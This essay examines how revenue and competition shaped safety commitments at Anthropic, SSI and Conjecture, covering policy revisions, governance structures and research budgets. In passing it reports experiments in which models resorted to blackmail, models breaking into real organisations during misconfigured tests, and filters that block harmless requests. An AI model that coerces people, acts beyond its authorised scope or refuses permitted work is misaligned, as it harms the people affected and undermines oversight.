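In May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced a $124 million Series A. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round, and the other investors included Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected the company to "concentrate on research in the immediate term". He also said it aimed to build more capable AI systems and then deploy them, so Anthropic, like Conjecture, was not departing from its stated plans when it later sold a product.

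Building powerful models wasn't new for Anthropic's leading researchers either. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, a critical essay, points out that several of them had developed GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI before Anthropic existed.

Anthropic raised $580 million in its Series B and said the money would help it build the infrastructure for large-scale safety experiments. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but kept it for safety research. By March 2023 it had begun to offer Claude to users because, according to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. When it announced its Series C later that year, Anthropic promised to improve its chat product and the service that connects Claude to other companies' software. A partner at the venture firm Spark Capital who specialised in software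 companies joined its board.

Anthropic held Claude back, giving up a chance to release a chatbot before ChatGPT. This is good evidence that safety concerns influenced its early decisions, even at a commercial cost. But the reason for waiting no longer applied once other companies had released similar models.

### Why Anthropic says it has to sell

Anthropic says it sells products mainly because research on the strongest models needs the revenue, and because a strong market position gives a company influence over the standards other developers follow.

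*Core views on AI safety* explains why Anthropic wanted its own frontier models, the most capable in existence. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to retrain a model and study its internal workings, which they can't do with ordinary access to another company's product. Anthropic recognised that this research could, as a side effect, speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

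The best evidence of influence is the Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety rules that Anthropic published in September 2023. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so. They say the frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. But most of this influence on other companies came before Anthropic's sales took off, so having a frontier model may have mattered more than having a large market share.

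By its own figures, Anthropic's run rate, which scales recent sales up to a full year, rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. The company is still at financial risk because it has to order computing power long before it knows how much customers will buy. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reports Amodei's warning that growth forecasts wrong by just one year could mean bankruptcy. For example, a company with annual sales of $50 billion might expect them to triple and order $100 billion of computing for the next year. If the growth came a year late, the company would owe twice its annual sales.

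Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure". He added that its safety work, which he thought exceeded that of other companies, made this harder. An updated Fortune article (2025) quotes both him and the resignation letter of Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safety research team at Anthropic. Sharma wrote that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". The passage quoted from his letter doesn't blame customers or investors in particular, but together the two statements suggest that revenue has not relieved the pressure.

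### More safety research, but what share?

A company that grows this fast can greatly expand its safety research while giving it much lower priority. Suppose a company spends all its revenue, which rises from $1 billion to $47 billion, and the share that goes to safety falls from 30% to 3%. Its safety budget still grows nearly fivefold, from $300 million to $1.41 billion, while its spending on everything else grows 65-fold.

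The larger safety budget pays for more experiments, and other developers can use the results. But because safety research gets a smaller share of spending, its researchers have to keep up with models on which the rest of the company spends far more, and they may have less say in the company's decisions.

Anthropic's publications mainly show how much safety research it does, not what share of its resources that research receives. Besides its interpretability research on Claude 3 Sonnet, the company has published experiments in which its own models resorted to blackmail under certain conditions, even though such results reflect badly on them. There is much less evidence about the share. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, but its 2026 policy did not do so. As with Apollo Research, outsiders lack the head counts needed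 to determine the share.

There is better evidence that customer demand doesn't determine all of Anthropic's safety work. Holden Karnofsky led the 2026 rewrite of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he says researchers prioritized filters that stop Claude from helping people make chemical or biological weapons largely because the old policy created pressure to do so. The filters sometimes block harmless requests, and staff have to deal with the complaints. Improving the filters took cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and Karnofsky doubts Anthropic would have achieved that without something like the policy.

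### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Under the original policy, Anthropic promised to adopt stricter safeguards as its models became capable of more dangerous things, and to pause development and deployment if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause.

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for a more dangerous model aren't ready | Pause, with an exception if competitors go ahead without similar safeguards | Delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
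| Existing protections against chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic's own commitment | The same |
| Security that could stop a hostile state from stealing a model | Anthropic's own commitment for future models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Plans for future safeguards | Broad standards, largely undefined | A public roadmap of specific but nonbinding goals |
| Reporting on risk | Reports on models' abilities and safeguards | Overall risk reports every three to six months, covering some unreleased models |

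Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes two situations in which the company would still delay a highly capable model. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it would wait until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, though this commitment ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can already make a strong safety case, Anthropic would wait until it can make one too. Neither commitment would apply in a close race against a careless competitor, when commercial pressure to continue would be strong.

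The company had loosened the policy before. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version allowed exceptions only in an extreme emergency, and the second version also allowed them when competitors lacked equivalent safeguards. The policy's changelog shows that in March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below. In May 2025, the month it first applied the stricter standard to a model, it stopped requiring its security to withstand sophisticated insiders. The essay *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* criticised the company at the time. Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026.

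### Anthropic's reasons for the change

Anthropic argued that one company can't keep the risk from AI low if the others don't cooperate. If Anthropic paused while careless developers continued, those developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It also said that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. A single company might be unable to implement some safeguards in the old policy, such as a security standard that would probably require help from national security agencies.

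The argument about competitors is correct only if Anthropic restrains its rivals enough to offset the risk its own models add. Suppose Anthropic's models add one percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe and two rivals add two points each, for a total of about five. If Anthropic paused and the rivals carried on as before, the total would fall to four. But if the pause led the rivals to abandon safeguards they had copied from Anthropic, and they then added three points each, the total would rise to six. Nobody has measured how much Anthropic restrains its rivals, and Anthropic has a financial interest in its own estimate because billions of dollars in revenue depend on it.

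Another reason Karnofsky gives is commercial pressure. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have committed Anthropic to a pause that could be "extremely damaging to the company". He therefore felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. He thinks staff can assess risk more honestly when a worrying conclusion doesn't automatically require a pause.

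That is a sensible reason to change a badly designed rule. It also shows how commercial stakes can weaken a safety commitment without any request from investors or customers. As the company stood to lose more from a pause, it became harder to admit that one was due.

The timing of the change is poor evidence of its cause. CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026), a CNN report, notes that in the same week the US defence secretary threatened to cancel a $200 million contract unless Anthropic relaxed its limits on military use. Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the new policy for about a year, which would make the threat an unlikely cause. A source in the report said Anthropic would not drop its objections to AI-controlled weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The contract was worth less than half a percent of the yearly run rate Anthropic reported three months later,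 but the government was also threatening to blacklist the company. Anthropic's refusal is evidence against the idea that it would give up any principle for money.

### How critics read the revision

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that many now expected it to make some effort on safety, "but nothing that would much interfere with business plans". Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, said the company was shifting into "triage mode" because methods of managing risk weren't keeping up with AI, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*.

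Others doubted that the old pledge had ever been firm. A critic commenting on Karnofsky's post wrote that the pledge really depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought a pause was a good idea. Karnofsky agrees that the company let people believe the pledge was more binding than it was. He doesn't believe such a policy would make any frontier developer pause on its own for long.

Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but became more positive. They thought it better to admit a constraint than to keep a promise the company wouldn't follow, and they valued the new reports on unreleased models. They still worried that dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would weaken their policies without adding similar reports. They also thought Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on competitors,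 such as requiring its board to approve the release of models above a certain level of ability, which would have been a small burden.

Competition clearly changed what Anthropic was willing to promise, and with so much revenue at stake, its commercial and safety reasons for keeping up with competitors are hard to separate. But the revision concerned the conditions for building and releasing models, not what safety researchers study, so it isn't a shift in research agenda.

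### The pauses of summer 2026

Six months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic paused some of its training anyway. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, it said it had paused some higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks in which models learn by trial and error, for several weeks. It said it had also halted external cyber evaluations, which test a model's hacking ability. In July it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

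A company that always put growth first would have been reluctant to slow the training of its next model, so the pauses are evidence that commercial pressure did not determine all of Anthropic's decisions. They also show that Anthropic could still stop work when no rule required it to.

They are a much weaker test than the pause in the old policy. Anthropic could keep selling its existing models, and the interruption lasted weeks, whereas Karnofsky thought that meeting the old policy's highest standards might take years. A company whose models have just attacked outsiders also has commercial reasons to act, since customers may leave and victims may sue. Halting the cyber evaluations prevented further accidents of that kind but also reduced the evidence about what the models could do.

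### Safe Superintelligence without a product

Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024. They said that waiting to sell anything would protect the company's safety work from short-term commercial pressure.

Investors accepted those terms. According to The Insider, a Russian news site, they valued the company at $32 billion in April 2025 and had invested more than $3 billion before July 2026. Nvidia then invested an undisclosed sum, reportedly several billion dollars. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* puts Nvidia's investment at about $5 billion and SSI's total funding at $7 billion. At least one of these figures must be imprecise, since Nvidia's $5 billion and the earlier $3 billion add up to more than $7 billion. SSI has just over 50 employees.

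SSI has revealed very little about its research. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) reported in July that the company had given no public demonstration in two years, and that Nvidia had invested only after getting "rare access" to its secret work. Sutskever has said that SSI studies neglected aspects of how the human brain works. That could describe research on safety, making AI more capable, or both, so outsiders can't tell how much of SSI's effort goes into safety.

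The no-product policy became less firm over time. In November 2025 Sutskever told Patel that he still saw merit in staying out of the market, but that the plan might change because superintelligence could take a long time to build and because there was value in letting the world experience powerful AI. In August 2026, according to Globes, the SSI investor Gavin Baker said the company intended to launch its first language model within days. Selling the model would clearly break with the founding plan, though a limited release to test its safety would be easier to reconcile with that plan.

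The experts Globes consulted thought SSI's main advance was a model that updates itself as it reads, so it retains a document after the conversation ends. They expected this to make the model safer, but Globes considered that far from certain. A model that keeps updating could also be harder to test, because customers would use a different version from the one testers examined. If the account is right, SSI worked on new capabilities even during two years without customers.

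### Whether avoiding customers removes the pressure

For at least two years, SSI's researchers have had no customers asking for a faster chatbot or complaining about blocked requests. This freedom may be very helpful to people working on a hard problem. But the company's investors still need a return, and Globes reports that some are thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. Globes names no sources, but such pressure would not be surprising.

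SSI's need for computing power means it will have to raise money again sooner. Suppose the company was spending $300 million a year on computing before the Nvidia deal. Ignoring other costs, $3 billion would have lasted ten years. The deal should give SSI about ten times as much computing power within a year. At the same price, that would cost $3 billion a year, so $7 billion would last only 28 months, even if none of it had been spent yet.

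Nvidia may be more patient than SSI's other investors, because it would profit from selling chips to SSI even if SSI never sold anything. That gives Nvidia a financial interest in research that uses a lot of computing power, whether or not such research is the best way to make AI safe.

SSI has therefore mostly postponed the pressure by avoiding customers, not removed it. Anthropic can hold back a new model while its older ones keep earning money. If SSI keeps to its original plan, its investors get nothing from sales until it releases a superintelligence, so the pressure to call the system safe would be greatest when a mistake would do the most harm. Selling a modest product earlier might make it easier for SSI to delay that release.

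### What this means for smaller companies

Few safety companies could copy SSI. Investors backed Sutskever because of his scientific record, and a less famous founder with the same plan would probably run out of money within a year or two. SSI's example shows that some investors will pay for research with no customers, but they might not pay for safety research unless they expected it to lead to an enormously valuable AI system.

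Anthropic's example is hard to apply to small companies for a different reason. Its customers pay for Claude, and its safety researchers need models like Claude to study, so the same expensive training serves both. At a small company that sells interpretability tools or tests for deception, product and research may also be closely linked, but the work doesn't give the company a frontier model or the influence that comes with one. The company can also do much less to speed up AI development, so it rarely has to choose between pausing and falling behind.

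Anthropic's choices can affect small safety companies because developers like it are among the few possible buyers of their evaluations. Version 3.0 required outside review of risk reports only in limited circumstances, which didn't apply to Anthropic's models at the time, although the company was already running trials of such reviews. Williams and Freund argued that a firm commitment to work with outside reviewers would signal demand and help these organisations grow. Such a commitment from one large developer could help a company like Apollo Research sell research that might otherwise have no buyer.

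## Whether founder control, charters and separate product arms protect unsold research

Founders who expect commercial pressure can prepare for it with voting rights, separate teams, a legal purpose, outside trustees or a reserved budget. Most of these measures determine who controls what the company works on, so they protect unsold research only if the people in control want to keep it.

### Founder control

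Conjecture's founders held a supermajority of the voting shares and said at launch that they hoped to keep it indefinitely, even if the company went public. A founder held the only board seat and had a triple vote in case the board grew.

No investor could therefore order Conjecture to drop its interpretability research or replace its chief executive. But the founders, still in control, replaced the research agenda themselves within a year. Their voting control also could not relieve the shortage of money that had narrowed the research.

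Founders who want to bind themselves to a promise have to give somebody else a veto. Nobody else had a veto over Conjecture's secrecy policy, and the company's critics in 2023 understood that Leahy could overturn it alone. British law lets a company entrench a rule in its articles so that the usual 75% vote of shareholders can't change it. All the shareholders acting together can still remove the rule, so an outsider, such as a charity, would need to own at least one share to be able to block this.

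Founder control also ends when the founders leave, which Anthropic has planned for in more detail than most companies. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned stock-market listing, describes a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The seven co-founders will hold it through a company of their own, in which each continuing founder has one vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Once most of them have gone and the share no longer exists, the board will split into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report. Outsiders who won every contested seat would then need at least two annual elections to replace most of the directors. This slows a takeover, but it doesn't commit anyone to a particular kind of research.

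### Separate product teams

A separate product team, such as Conjecture's Lemma Labs, can keep a customer's urgent request from pulling a researcher off an experiment, but it doesn't protect the researchers' salaries if both teams spend from the same account.

The invented firm has 13 researchers and seven product staff, each costing $250,000 a year. After a year it has $5 million left and no sales, and the founders hire three more engineers to try to save the product. The remaining cash now lasts about ten and a half months instead of twelve, so the researchers lose nearly seven weeks of funding even though none of them has changed teams.

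The founders could avoid this by putting the research money into a separate organisation at the start. A new investor would then probably want shares only in the product company, and the research organisation would have to find its next funding elsewhere.

Conjecture's 2022 promise that products would not compete with research also did not cover the research itself becoming the product, as eventually happened. Once CoEm was for sale, there was no longer a clear boundary between the two.

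Strict separation also has a drawback, because researchers can't learn from failures in customers' systems if the teams never talk. A company could let researchers see those failures without giving product managers a say in what the researchers study. Apollo Research, which has separate product and research teams, may eventually show whether that works.

### Public benefit corporations

Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance profit against a stated public benefit. This duty protects a board that wants to keep unprofitable research, but does much less to stop a board from cutting it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that this legal form lets directors consider the public interest but doesn't make them directly accountable to the public.

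Stockholders in a private company need 2% of its shares to enforce the duty in court. That is $600,000 worth if the company is valued at $30 million, and $30 billion worth at the $1.5 trillion valuation that The Standard reports Anthropic expects. If Anthropic went public, $2 million of shares would be enough. A few safety-minded investors could then bring a case, though they would probably lose if the directors were informed and had no personal stake in the decision.

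A broad purpose would also give them few grounds to object. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The company's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) divides this into five goals, including solving the technical problems of AI safety, strengthening democracy and expanding prosperity. Its examples of progress range from finding security flaws in software to speeding up reports on an Ebola outbreak. If Anthropic moved 50 researchers from studying deceptive models to designing medicines, it could say with some justification that they were still serving the same purpose.

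A narrower purpose would settle more disputes. If a company's charter committed it to publishing free research on detecting deception in AI models, stockholders could easily show a judge that it had published nothing for two years. But if researchers discovered that another problem was more dangerous, the company would still have a legal duty to publish on deception. The protection also isn't permanent, because since 2020 Delaware has let a company give up public benefit status with the approval of its board and a simple majority of its voting stock, unless its charter sets a higher threshold.

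### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust so that its directors would not answer only to investors. The Trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and elect their successors. It holds a special class of stock, Class T, that lets it appoint and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The number of directors it could appoint grew over time and as the company raised money. In 2026 Anthropic announced that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, had given Trust-appointed directors a majority on the board.

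The Trust soon lost that majority. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), Jay Kreps, another of the Trust's directors, resigned in May, and the Trust had not replaced him by 7 October. For more than four months, then, it had the right to a majority but didn't use it. This left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by stockholders, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could normally break a tie.

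The Trust has appointed directors, but there is no public record of it removing one or using any other power, or of its directors blocking the release of a model. The Trust may have influenced decisions in private, and Anthropic's managers may have avoided proposals they expected its directors to reject.

The Trust is poorly placed to notice a gradual loss of unsold research. Anthropic does not expect it to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy, and a cut in safety researchers from 10% of staff to 5% could easily pass as ordinary strategy. The company has to warn the Trust before certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but moving researchers to product teams a few at a time probably wouldn't require a warning. If the trustees did object, they would have to work through the directors, because they couldn't dismiss the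 chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out.

The trustees would also need to judge which research was worth keeping. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic on the Trust's design, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a group of experts in AI and ethics. But of the five initial trustees, only Paul Christiano was known mainly for alignment research. The others ran organisations in policy research, global health and charity.

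Stockholders can change Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust without its consent if a large enough supermajority agrees. Anthropic included this option because the arrangement was experimental, and it set the required majority to rise as the Trust gained power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the concern that such an override could leave the Trust with little authority. loops found no override in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement. Anthropic has not published that agreement, so outsiders can't tell how large the supermajority must be.

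The planned listing would rearrange these powers:

| | Early October 2026 | After the planned listing |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Four of seven board seats, one of them vacant | A majority of the board seats |
| Founders | Two seats, held by Dario and Daniela Amodei | 50.1% of the votes for the remaining seats |
| Outside investors | One seat, elected by preferred stockholders | Votes for the remaining seats, but the founders can outvote them |
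| Other employees | No special class of votes | Votes on certain limited matters |

The Trust may need the founders' agreement to complete its board majority. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an aggregator's rewrite of Canadian news coverage, reports that the Trust would choose three of seven directors outright. It would nominate a fourth, but only with the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control.

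Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it serves good governance more than AI safety. The new structure would make it hard for outside investors to redirect Anthropic's research, but would protect that research much less if the founders decided to redirect it themselves.

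### Springing governance

In 2023 Conjecture's critics suggested that its founders agree to hand their votes to a board of outside advisers at a set point, for example when the company reached a certain valuation or total investment, or when there were signs that human-level AI was near. Founders and investors would keep their financial shares. This arrangement, called springing governance, lets founders move quickly while the company is small and gives them more supervision once it becomes powerful. Anthropic's Trust gained its directors in a similar way.

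An agreement that transfers control to an outside board at a set valuation can take effect too late to protect the research. Suppose a company raises money at a valuation of $80 million and agrees that the founders' votes will pass to an outside board at $500 million. Over the next two years, its revenue grows from nothing to $20 million, and it moves 15 of its 20 safety researchers to the product. New investors pay 25 times revenue, which values the company at $500 million, and the outside board takes control on the day the round closes. By then the company has five people on unsold research, customers under contract, and investors who have just paid for fast growth. The board could order the company to rebuild the research team, but that might take another year and would upset nearly all of the new investors.

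Conjecture, worth about $30 million by its critics' figures, would never have reached that trigger. With a $25 million trigger, the founders would have lost control in their first year, and they would have been very unlikely to agree to that.

A company can also raise millions without crossing a valuation threshold by issuing debt that later converts into shares, since such debt often sets no valuation. Conjecture seems to have raised much of its money this way. A trigger based on total investment avoids this problem if it includes convertible debt. A trigger based on signs of human-level AI would be even easier to dispute, since the founders would lose their votes by admitting that they had seen any.

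Tying the trigger to the research itself would make more sense as a way to protect it. For example, the votes could pass to the outside board if fewer than a quarter of the staff worked on unsold research for six months. Most of the researchers would still be there when the board took over. But after looking at the bank balance, the board might make the same cuts the founders had planned.

Legal control can also fail when a board tries to use it. Conjecture's critics thought OpenAI, whose nonprofit parent controlled the business, had a notably better structure. Five months later, the nonprofit's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, but he returned within days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman selected the current board and that nearly every director of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation also sits on it.

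A critic quoted in the same article argues that a governance structure has to work even under less agreeable successors, and cites Ben & Jerry's as a warning. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, an independent board kept responsibility for the brand's social mission. In 2022 Unilever sold the brand's Israeli business over that board's objections.

### Reserved research budgets

A company can protect unsold research more directly by promising it a minimum share of staff or money. Much depends on the wording:

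| | Easy to evade | Harder to evade |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | "Safety research" | Research that no customer pays for and no planned product needs |
| Minimum | "Substantial investment" | 25% of staff, averaged over a year |
| Who checks | Managers | An outside auditor with access to project records |
| Reporting | Occasional announcements | Yearly public head counts by team |
| Penalty | An explanation | Payment of the shortfall to an outside research group |
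| Changes to the rule | The board decides | An outside body has to consent |

The invented firm that grew to 60 staff had only nine people on unsold research. A 25% minimum would require 15, so the firm would be six short. At $250,000 a year for each missing researcher, it would owe an outside group $1.5 million a year. For each researcher it moved to the product, the firm would pay both a salary and the penalty, and the outside group would have the money to continue the research.

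A company in crisis could also meet a percentage requirement more easily than a fixed minimum. If the firm shrank to 20 people, a 25% rule would keep five of them on unsold research. A fixed minimum of 15 would take up three quarters of the staff and might put the firm out of business. Under either rule, managers could still give the protected work to their least experienced staff. Investors would also presumably pay less for a company that had to reserve a quarter of its payroll.

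No alignment startup appears to have adopted a binding rule like this. OpenAI made a similar promise in July 2023, when it pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligence over four years. It named no outside auditor and set no penalty for breaking the promise. In May 2024 the two leaders of the team responsible for this research left, and OpenAI disbanded the team. According to press reports, the team had never received anything close to the promised amount.

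Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the research could have received a very small share of the company's computing power. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023, then on one reading of the promise the team would have received 20 units over four years, or five a year. If OpenAI was using 1,000 units a year by the fourth year, the team's share that year would have been 0.5%.

Anthropic has promised much more money, though apparently without reserving it for safety research. In October 2026 it committed 5% of its shares to a new public benefit fund. According to *Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (2026), an editorial on the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, Anthropic had given no date for stockholder approval and had not explained who would govern the fund. The site values the shares at about $48 billion. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*,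 Amodei has listed the contribution among the costly decisions that show Anthropic's commitment.

If the fund paid out 4% a year and a tenth of that went to unsold safety research, researchers would get about $190 million a year, roughly what some of the largest AI safety grantmakers spend now. Much of it could go to researchers outside Anthropic, and Anthropic's managers would have no say over their work. But the fund's value would rise with Anthropic's share price, so the fund's managers might hesitate to pay for research that could hurt the company.

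### Donors inside a company

Donors can also pay a company directly for research it can't sell, as they do at Apollo Research. The company has to spend a restricted grant on the agreed project, but the grant can free the company's own money for something else. Suppose a firm spends $2 million a year on alignment theory and a donor adds $1 million. If the firm then moves $1 million of its own money from theory to products, spending on theory stays at $2 million, and the donor has in effect paid for $1 million of product work.

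The donor could prevent this by giving the grant only if the firm keeps spending its own $2 million. The firm would have to publish its research spending, or at least show it to the donor's auditor. A small company short of cash might turn down the grant because it could no longer cut its research in an emergency. Donors who want the work to survive the company's failure would do better to employ the researchers at a separate nonprofit, though they might have to compete with the company's salaries and stock options to keep them.
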